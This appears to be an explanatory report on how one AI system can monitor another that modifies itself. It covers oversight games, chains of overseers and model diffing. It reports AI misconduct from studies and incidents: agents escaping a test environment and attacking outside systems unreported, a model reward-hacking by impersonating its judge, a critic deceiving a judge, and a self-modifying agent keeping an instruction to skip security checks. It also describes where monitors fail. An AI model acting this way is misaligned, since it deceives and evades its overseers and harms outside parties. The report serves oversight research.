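# Using one AI system to monitor another that changes itself

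## What does it mean for an AI system to reorganise itself, and what can another AI observe?

An AI system modifies itself when it produces or directs a change to its own weights, code, memory or successor. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine more capable than any person at intellectual work could also design better machines. Self-modification remained mostly theoretical for decades, but some forms are now routine. Agents keep notes that alter how they handle the next task, a few rewrite the programs they run on, and AI companies use each model to help build the next. People cannot read all of these changes as they happen, so an obvious proposal is to have a second AI read them. How well that can work depends on which part of the system changes, how fast it changes, and how much of the change the second AI can see.

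### Weights, activations and scaffolds

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds these through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*. A large model has billions of them, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The intermediate results are its *activations*. The model computes new activations for every input, and they are discarded afterwards unless someone records them.

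Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task without examples to copy, a rule or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint's weights from a later one's gives the *weight difference*, ΔW = W(after) − W(before), which contains the net effect of the training in between, in a form no human can read.

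A model on its own only produces text. The *scaffold* is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn it into an agent, which carries out tasks over many steps. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, describe the parts of an agent. Its weights and source code together determine how it makes decisions. The source code includes standing instructions, which the agent loads into its working memory (in practice, the model's current input text) at the start of each task. Some agents also have a long-term memory for facts and past experiences, and a library of tools (programs they can call).

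*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a pair A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The agent changes over generations by the rule Aₜ₊₁ = IMPROVE(A₀, …, Aₜ; Sₜ). The next version depends on all the versions so far and on Sₜ, the information that prompts the update, such as test results, criticism or logs. An update can change θ, Σ or both. Which part changes matters to a monitor because Σ is largely text and code that a person could read, while θ is not.

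### What counts as self-modification

Public discussion mostly uses a narrower and more dramatic term, recursive self-improvement. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, explains it in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) as asking an AI to create a better AI, then asking the new AI to do the same, and so on. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies apply the term whenever feedback from AI helps improve a model, while others apply it only to a fully autonomous process.

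*ReSI* (2026), which applies a loop of this kind to safety, cites a finer distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy between self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, in which each new version is better at optimising the versions after it. A monitor has to track even plain self-modification, because an agent that edits itself is no longer the one that was checked, even if the edit makes it worse or merely different.

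The word "self" is also used loosely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that improvement can happen across a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, without any single program rewriting itself. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, contrasts this with a "hard" form, in which an AI alters its own structure rather than just the values of its weights, and keeps its memories and goals. The post's example is a language model that swaps one type of internal component for another and survives the change, which the poster calls completely unrealistic. A purer theoretical case is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design for provably optimal self-modification. It requires complete self-knowledge, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, and is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

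### Four kinds of change

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists the ways AI systems now take part in their own improvement: they revise their outputs, adapt their scaffolds while in use, train on data they generate, and increasingly do AI research. Another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), sorts methods first by whether they update the model or only the scaffold. For monitoring, it helps to also consider how long each kind of change takes. The durations below are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a large project can exceed any of them.

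Changes to memory and prompts take minutes. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes an agent that fails a task because it used the wrong date format in a call to an outside program. A second component reads the log of the failure, finds the cause and writes a short "lesson" to long-term memory. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves the lesson and adds it to the start of the text the model reads. Leaving out other inputs, the probability of taking action a in situation s changes from π_θ(a | s) to π_θ(a | s, L), where L is the lesson and θ is the model's weights, which do not change. Humans design the procedure, but nobody has to approve each lesson. Working examples go back at least to 2023. Liu and van der Schaar describe Generative Agents, a simulation similar to the game The Sims, in which characters reflected on their experiences and stored conclusions, such as a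 new interest in academic research, that shaped their later plans.

Rewriting the scaffold's code is more likely to take hours, since each rewrite has to run before anyone can tell whether it works. *ReSI* describes AIDE², a research agent in which each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. People control a loop like this mostly through the test for accepting rewrites. If the test is fixed and external, humans still choose what the system is rewarded for, even if they read none of the code. More open-ended designs let the system change the criteria as well. Zittrain's worry applies to those designs: if each AI also refines the definition of "better", its descendants a few generations later might be quite different from it.

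Weights change through training, which takes anything from hours to weeks. STaR (2022) is an early self-directed version. It starts with a few worked examples and a larger set of problems that come with answers only. The model attempts the problems, fine-tuning on the reasoning that led to correct answers updates its weights, and the updated model tries again. Liu and van der Schaar stress that humans specified nearly everything in this loop, including the order of the tasks and the learning method. A-Evolve-Training, an AI system with more control over the process, ran four rounds of experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters (roughly, weights), as Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports. It tried different training techniques and used the results to change its approach to later experiments. The benchmark gains were modest. *SIA* (2026) combines scaffold edits with weight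 updates, so a monitor cannot assume that the two will happen separately.

In the slowest kind of reorganisation, which takes weeks or months, the system helps to build its successor. Most of the evidence for this comes from companies' own statements. OpenAI said that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Anthropic says that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. The Los Angeles Times explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, under human direction.

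In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) introduce a taxonomy for this kind of activity and examine how far it has gone. Several leading labs report that AI generates most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That finding is limited to what labs disclose, and the RAND researchers found no systematic reporting on what share of the work labs have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement comes from AI's ideas. Few outsiders get the access needed for estimates such as the one by the evaluation nonprofit METR of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, reported in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Anthropic said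 in a filing for its stock-market listing that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and create its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a split between observers who see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop and others who see it as people using tools. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs "magically" producing better and better AIs is nonsense, since a system would also have to enhance its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He may be right about the runaway loop, but a model that leads a quarter of the research already has plenty of opportunity to influence its successor,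 whether or not the successor is much better.

### What a monitor can see

A monitor is an AI model or automatic detector that watches another system while it runs or trains. It can most easily collect the system's *actions*, such as the commands an agent runs, the files it edits and the messages it sends. These show what the system did in the situations that came up, but little about what it would do in others. The *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but a model can also reach an answer through computation that does not appear in the text.

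A monitor needs a model's *activations* to see how it computes an output. *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (Carranza, Pai and colleagues, 2023) argued that two models can give identical outputs to the same inputs for different "reasons", so a monitor would have to look at their internal processing to tell them apart. One common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a single property from the activations. The model's *weights* are more complete, because they determine how it will process every input, including those nobody has tried, but they are hard to interpret.

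An overseer can also examine the *record of changes*, which includes code revisions, memory entries, training data and training logs. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* keeps the scaffold as a source-code repository, so an overseer can inspect each modification before anyone tests the new agent, although inspection does not establish what the new agent can do. For changes to weights, the record is largely the training data, which can be misleading. Carranza and colleagues worried that a model that creates or selects its own training data could use it to steer its own behaviour, and in 2023 they knew of no method for checking such data for an ulterior goal. It also matters who keeps the record, because an agent with insider-level access might be able to edit the log of its own changes. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents inside labs have such access to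 the most sensitive code, data and models.

These signals are not interchangeable. The lesson about date formats does not change the weights, so a monitor that only compares checkpoints would report no change. A monitor that reads only the scaffold's code could miss a round of fine-tuning.

A monitor can see no more than its operator can. For a model that runs on its developer's own servers, access usually looks something like this:

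| Signal | Developer | Outside evaluator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | All that it logs | Those in the evaluator's own tests, plus any logs the developer shares | Those in the user's own sessions |
| Chain of thought | Full text | Full text if the developer agrees | Often a summary or nothing |
| Activations | Yes | Only by special agreement | No |
| Weights | Yes | Only by special agreement | No |
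| Record of changes | Yes, as far as it keeps one | Whatever the developer shows | Release notes, plus any memory the product displays |

Open-weight models are the exception. Anyone who downloads one can read its weights and activations, though usually not the full record of how the developer trained it.

Outside evaluators often see more than the public does. Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access for their study, but heavily redacted the published version. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at the rival company OpenAI, attributes some of the doubts about METR's result to those redactions. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the redacted material included the evidence METR had found most useful, and that the stated reason for withholding it was that it might help competitors develop similar techniques. RAND's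 *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) had predicted that companies would guard their proprietary knowledge and make automation hard to track from outside.

### Monitoring and auditing

An *audit* is a bounded investigation of one fixed version of a system, usually before its use or release. Auditors can take days, try thousands of inputs and examine the internals if they have access. Their findings apply to the version they examined. A monitor works alongside the live system, often with seconds or less for each judgement, and has to judge whatever the system happens to do. Self-modification causes problems for audits first, because an agent that writes itself a lesson on the afternoon after an audit already differs slightly from the version that was audited.

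For this reason, Carranza and colleagues called for active monitoring at several stages of a model's life, in addition to static benchmarks. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* gives companies similar advice, and cites an incident in which agents being tested by a leading AI developer attacked outside systems. More than 1,200 agents broke out of their test environment and coordinated on a makeshift message board. None of them alerted a researcher, and the developer did not notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack. The agents had not rewritten themselves, but the developer had failed to watch their behaviour. Because this happened during a test, it suggests that audits should be monitored too.

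### Three questions for a monitor

A monitor that can read an AI system's files can easily detect whether they have changed. It can compare checksums, which are short numbers computed from a file's contents and will almost certainly differ if even one weight or character has changed. Changes are harder to detect from outputs alone, because many models answer the same prompt differently on different occasions.

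A code revision comes with a readable list of the lines that changed. Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion weights can change billions of them slightly, and someone has to work out what those changes do to the model's behaviour, for example that it now refuses fewer requests.

Whether the change is dangerous depends on what the altered system will do in situations that have not arisen yet, and on what people are willing to accept from it.

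Detecting that a model has changed doesn't show whether the change is dangerous. In a 2023 hypothetical from Carranza and colleagues, a model edits two outdated facts in its own weights, changing the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden and the world chess champion from Magnus Carlsen to Ding Liren. A monitor that compares checksums would correctly report a change, but it would report harmful edits in the same way. A better monitor might also identify both edits, and a person could confirm that both are correct. Even then, Carranza and colleagues suggest, it might be possible to select innocent-looking edits that together change the model's behaviour in an unpredictable and undesirable way. They did not test this possibility experimentally.

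## What does scalable oversight offer for supervising a stronger system that keeps changing?

Judging what a changed system will do is harder when the system is more capable than the monitor. A weak chess player can watch every move of a grandmaster's game and still not know which move lost it. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how weaker but trusted overseers can supervise more capable systems. The overseer may be a person, a smaller AI model, or a person with AI assistance. The main methods date from 2018 to 2023 and assume people train the system.

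### Debate, reward models and weak teachers

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, which training then rewards. A judge who could never find the error in a long proof may be able to confirm it once a debater points to the faulty line. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that, under idealised assumptions, there are formal guarantees that such a game favours the truth, even against a much stronger opponent. Experiments often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is close to ordinary chatbot use, since a user usually has one model's answer and has to decide whether to accept it.

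*Recursive reward modelling*, also from 2018, begins with a reward model, which learns to predict what people would prefer. Reward models then give feedback to other models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes successively more capable reward models helping train increasingly powerful systems.

*Weak-to-strong generalisation*, from 2023, tests whether a strong model can learn from a teacher that makes mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. They fine-tune a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Then they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

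PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75. Any value above zero means the student scored higher than its teacher.

In all of these methods, people decide when the model changes. Many debate experiments use models whose weights stay fixed. Much of the other work, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, uses oversight to produce training signals. Training on those signals changes the supervised model, sometimes a great deal, but the developer runs the training and the overseer's verdicts determine which way the weights move.

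A system that modifies itself can change without any input from the overseer, as when an agent writes a lesson into its own memory. Debate can still help someone evaluate what the agent does next, and a reward model can still score its outputs. But each judgment or score is evidence only about the version that produced the output, and it has no effect unless someone can stop the agent or reverse the change. Weak-to-strong training, which teaches a model using a weaker overseer's labels, is less useful here because it applies only if the system's updates use those labels.

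Some researchers already define oversight more broadly. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the work of the AI research organisation Transluce, Schwettmann (2025) argued that even a model that perfectly matched human preferences would need continuous measurement once people were using it. She asks how close a deployed system is to failure and which changes bring it closer. Transluce trains "investigator agents" to search for situations that trigger a particular behaviour, such as encouraging users to harm themselves. An overseer could repeat that search after every change to a system, although finding nothing wouldn't prove that the behaviour is gone.

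### A game between Guard and Houdini

Whether a weaker overseer succeeds presumably depends on how much weaker it is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, the overseer, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat oversight. Models play against each other in both roles, and each model receives separate ratings for its skill as Guard and as Houdini.

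The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, then:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

When the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. When the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard wins 9.1% of the time.

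These ratings describe skill at one game. Engels and colleagues also wanted to know how that skill depends on a model's general ability, for which they used its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of chatbot answers. They propose that skill at a game, E_d, depends on general ability, g, in three stages:

- E_d = E₁ when g is at most g₁
- E_d = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
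- E_d = E₂ when g is at least g₂

Below g₁, a player is too weak for differences in ability to matter, like a toddler at chess. Above g₂, further ability makes no difference, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. In between, skill at the game rises in a straight line with slope α. If α is 2, each extra point of general ability adds two points of skill. To test this, Engels and colleagues had language models write programs for a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy. The results followed the three stages, with some deviations among the weaker models.

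They then applied the framework to four games that resemble oversight more closely. *Mafia* is a party game in which five villagers, the Guards, discuss which player is secretly trying to eliminate them. In *Debate*, the Guard is the judge and the debaters are Houdinis. In *Backdoor Code*, a Houdini tries to hide a malfunction in a working program, and the Guard then inspects the program. *Wargames* is a role-play in which an AI at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the escape succeeded.

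The table shows how skill in each role changed with general ability. It also gives Engels and colleagues' estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a target whose general Elo is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
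| Backdoor Code | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about the same | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, while a random Guard almost never wins the other games. Wargames shows that it isn't enough for Guards to improve faster than Houdinis. Its estimate is the lowest of the four, which implies that the first Guard starts too far behind for faster improvement to make up the difference. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis did better mainly because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Among the working programs, those from stronger models were no harder for Guards to detect.

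The percentages are also extrapolations. The 14 models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond the data and assumed that skill would not level off. The strongest model they tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and the slopes may differ for current models.

### Chains of overseers

The estimates in the table already account for *nested scalable oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The hope is that oversight will work better across several small gaps in capability than across one large gap. But each added step is another chance to fail, since the chain succeeds only if every step does.

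Engels and colleagues derive a formula for the case in which both slopes are 1:

P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δd − Δg + Δg/n) / 400)]^(−n)

Here n is the number of steps, and Δg, the general gap, is the difference in general Elo between the first Guard and the final Houdini. Δd, the domain gap, is the final Houdini's rating at the game minus the first Guard's. The percentages in the following example were calculated for this report with this formula and do not come from the paper.

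Suppose a Guard is 400 points behind a Houdini in general ability and also 400 points behind in the domain, so that a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability would be evenly matched. Oversight in a single step then succeeds 9.1% of the time. If it is split into two steps, each Guard is 200 points behind and wins 24.0% of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the chain works about 5.8% of the time (0.24 × 0.24), which is worse than the single step.

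If the domain gap is 0, the game favours Guards, since the first Guard is an even match for a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability. One step therefore succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead in the game and wins 76.0% of the time, so the chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. A third step lowers the chain's success rate to 55.7%. Engels and colleagues find the same pattern across a wide range of gaps. Chains of several steps help when the game favours the overseer, but a single step appears to be best when it favours the overseen system.

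Suppose the overseen systems keep changing. The developer plans the two-step chain with a domain gap of 0 and keeps both overseers unchanged, but the overseen model at each step gains 100 points of general Elo. With a slope of 1, its skill as a Houdini also rises by 100 points, roughly the difference between Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o on the study's leaderboard. Each Guard's lead shrinks from 200 points to 100, and its chance of winning falls from 76.0% to 64.0%.

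| General gap of 400 | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Domain gap 400 | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Domain gap 0 | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Domain gap 0, each overseen model gains 100 | 36.0% | 41.0% |

The two-step chain now succeeds 41% of the time. This is better than a single step against a model that has improved by the same amount, but worse than a single step against a model that had not changed. A gain of only 47 points at each step is enough to bring the chain back to 50%.

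This calculation assumes the overseers stay at their planned level, for instance because the developer saved a copy of each in advance. If the first overseen model instead kept its extra 100 points when it became an overseer, the chain would succeed about 49% of the time, provided the gain made it better at overseeing and left it just as trustworthy. Someone would need to check both conditions.

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens when a lab has to repeat the whole process. If p is the probability of failure each time, τ is the interval between repetitions and one failure is enough to lose control permanently, the probability of still being in control at time t is:

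P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each check has a 1% chance of failure, the chance that none fails drops below half after 69 checks, by this report's own calculation. A lab that checks one new version a week would reach that point in about 16 months, and a lab that checks one a day would reach it in about ten weeks. A system that changes often could therefore be dangerous even if each check is quite reliable.

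### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the success rates assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues only ran experiments on single steps, and they warn that dependencies between steps could either compound errors or reduce them. In the two-step example with 76% success at each step, the chain could succeed anywhere from 52% of the time, if the two Guards would never fail in the same circumstances, to 76%, if they would always fail in the same circumstances and the second step therefore added no risk.

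An unnoticed flaw at one step makes things worse if it lowers the chance of success at the next. One experiment shows how a flaw can pass from a system to its successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperagents, a self-modifying system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own procedure for making edits. Researchers gave the system contaminated test tasks, and it added a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. The experiment did not include a chain of overseers, but any overseer descended from the flawed version might have accepted the same insecure code. Monitors can also share weaknesses with the systems they watch, which matters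 most when a developer upgrades the monitor.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Trust Functions*. They trained a small network to estimate from a teacher model's activations whether each of the teacher's answers was correct, then trained a student model only on the answers that scored highest. In a single step, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters and 52.6% accuracy on general-knowledge questions trained a student with 14 billion parameters to 87.1%, about the same as the 87.0% the student reached when trained on correct answers. They also built chains in which each trained student taught the next, larger model, and the gains compounded from one generation to the next.

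So mistakes do not have to accumulate along a chain if something filters them out. However, none of these models was trying to deceive its teacher, and accuracy on exam questions is not the same as trustworthiness. The filter also needed some correct answers to learn from, and it became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

### Does general ability predict skill at oversight?

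The nested formula converts a model's general rating into an estimate of its skill as an overseer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure, since it partly reflects which answers people like. More recent experiments raise doubts about the conversion itself.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors and compared their performance with the best possible result on the same task. Even with the clearest signal, the models fell short by an average of 39.1 percentage points and stayed near chance, although a 20-line program could achieve the best result. More capable models did not have noticeably smaller shortfalls, and several of the most advanced were among the worst. With only nine models, however, the comparison could have missed a small or moderate effect. Telling seven of the models what to compare removed 61% of their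 shortfall, which suggests that most of the problem was not a lack of ability.

Debate results are similarly hard to predict from general ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4, which started at almost the same level, fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that decline was not quite statistically significant. Panels of several AI judges didn't reliably help either. This is a problem for automated monitoring because humans benefited most clearly from debate but are also the slowest judges.

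*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of the inconsistency. The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge's general ability did not predict which pairs would benefit. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate.

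For a system that changes itself, one such test would not be enough. An update could make the system better at hiding errors without changing its general rating, and the nested formula would then predict no loss of oversight. Someone would have to measure the system's skill at the oversight game again to notice the change. Engels and colleagues ran 50 Wargames for each pair of models, which would be a lot of testing to repeat after every small edit.

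### Can a fixed judge keep up with a model that is learning?

A chain of overseers also relies on each model staying as it was when its overseer checked it. The study had a minor version of this problem, since AI companies may have updated some of the models during the two months of experiments. Engels and colleagues treated the models as fixed because they thought any changes would make little difference. Pu and colleagues expect larger problems in systems that can also revise how they improve themselves, since those revisions may invalidate the results of earlier checks.

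The most direct evidence on judging a model that keeps changing comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) kept a judge fixed while the model it judged kept learning. The model attempted maths problems, and the judge, a smaller and weaker model, decided whether each solution was correct. The judge's verdicts were the reward for reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

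Without a critic, the judge soon became unreliable. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as *reward hacking*. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated another participant, such as the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights had stayed the same, but its verdicts got worse because the solutions it was reading had changed.

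In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in favour of its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than they had without a critic. The solver's accuracy did not collapse after its peak, which was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to short responses, its verdicts deteriorated faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic partly offset this.

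The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it won almost every exchange by writing at great length, which swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. They report that the critic in a similarly designed study by Wells and colleagues learned to deceive the judge with spurious criticisms.

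Preliminary trials with a fixed critic did no better than trials with no critic. The judge could stay the same only because the critic was learning alongside the solver. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the critic also responded to a model that was changing. A weak model criticised the strong model's current answers instead of supplying answers to copy, and the strong model improved over successive rounds of training.

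Supervision methods that work for one pair of models may need adjusting for another. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents try to improve weak-to-strong training on small models. In five days the agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, whereas two researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. But one of the agents' best ideas improved results by only half a point when applied to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, which was within random variation. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not found the right way to draw out what the larger model knew. A change in the data can cause similar trouble. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that students rarely use their abilities as fully when the teacher labels examples that differ from those it learned on.

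Developers can adjust an overseer while it is in use, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method with formal guarantees. Training a critic alongside the system is harder. Kenton and colleagues could do it because they controlled every update to the solver and could update the critic in the same training run. They also used maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, and they expect persuasive errors to be harder to catch on questions of judgement. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold does not necessarily produce a matching critic, so its developer would have to retrain one against each new version before the agent changed again.

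## How can a monitor find out what an update changed inside a model?

A developer who kept the previous version of a model can compare its internals with those of the updated version, a technique known as *model diffing*. Unlike judging outputs, this doesn't require waiting for the changed system to do something. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) liken it to programmers reviewing only the changed lines of a program instead of rereading all of it. Its main advantage is that nobody has to know in advance what kind of change to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a diff might have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release, although that is a guess. Anthropic has used model diffing on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how signs that the model recognised tests emerged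 during training. The evidence on how well diffing works comes from models that people changed, not from systems that modified themselves.

### Subtracting activations

The simplest method is to run both versions on the same text and subtract. At layer ℓ of the model and position j in the text, the difference is:

δ(ℓ, j) = h_new(ℓ, j) − h_old(ℓ, j)

Here h is the list of activations at that point, which has 4,096 numbers in one common 8-billion-parameter design. The difference for a single text depends heavily on that text. Averaging the differences over thousands of unrelated texts cancels much of what varies from text to text and leaves whatever the update changed across all of them.

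Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how finetuning changed a model's activations on 10,000 samples of web text. They used a middle layer and only the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each sample. The difference is a list of numbers, so they needed a way to turn it into words. One method inserts the difference into a prompt that has the model repeat a word, and records which words the model predicts instead. Another, called *steering*, adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it writes.

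One of their test models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers steered it with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee". The words it predicted in the repetition test included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across their test models, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 predicted words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

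The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, the model can reduce its errors by representing that theme whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the new model's activations with the old model's, but only along the direction of the difference. All three models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the constant theme had been interfering with those predictions.

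This explanation also implies that the average over random texts might contain almost no sign of an update that changes a model's behaviour only when a rare phrase appears. Analysing the weight difference ΔW directly, for example through its singular vectors, avoids having to choose the right texts.

### One dictionary for two models

An average also combines all the changes an update made. A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to separate them. It builds on the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as "the user has said something false".

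A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. For a given text x, feature j has a single strength, fⱼ(x), but a separate direction in each model:

h_old(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,old + b_old

h_new(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,new + b_new

The b terms are constants. Training looks for the dictionary that makes the following loss as small as possible:

L(x) = ½‖ε_old(x)‖ + ½‖ε_new(x)‖ + μ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (‖dⱼ,old‖ + ‖dⱼ,new‖)

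Double bars mean the length of a vector (a list of numbers). The ε terms are the errors left by the approximations. The last term is a sparsity penalty with strength μ, which pushes the crosscoder to use few features at a time.

If the update created a feature, the old model should have no use for it, so its direction in the old model should shrink towards zero. The usual test compares the two lengths:

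Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ,new‖ − ‖dⱼ,old‖) / max(‖dⱼ,new‖, ‖dⱼ,old‖)]

A feature counts as new if Δ is at least 0.9, lost if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a feature with a length of 2 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one has a Δ of 0.975, so it counts as new.

### Features that only look new

This test can go badly wrong, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. If a feature matters a little in the old model and a lot in the new one, the sparsity penalty can shrink its old direction to zero, because keeping that direction would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error.

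The penalty can also split a feature in two. Suppose a feature is equally present in both versions, with strength 1 and directions of length 1. Its penalty is μ(1 + 1), or 2μ. The crosscoder could instead learn one feature that reconstructs only the old model and another that reconstructs only the new one. The penalty is then μ(1 + 0) + μ(0 + 1), which is also 2μ, and the errors are identical, so training does not favor the single feature. A monitor relying on the split version would report that the update had removed one concept and added another, when nothing had changed.

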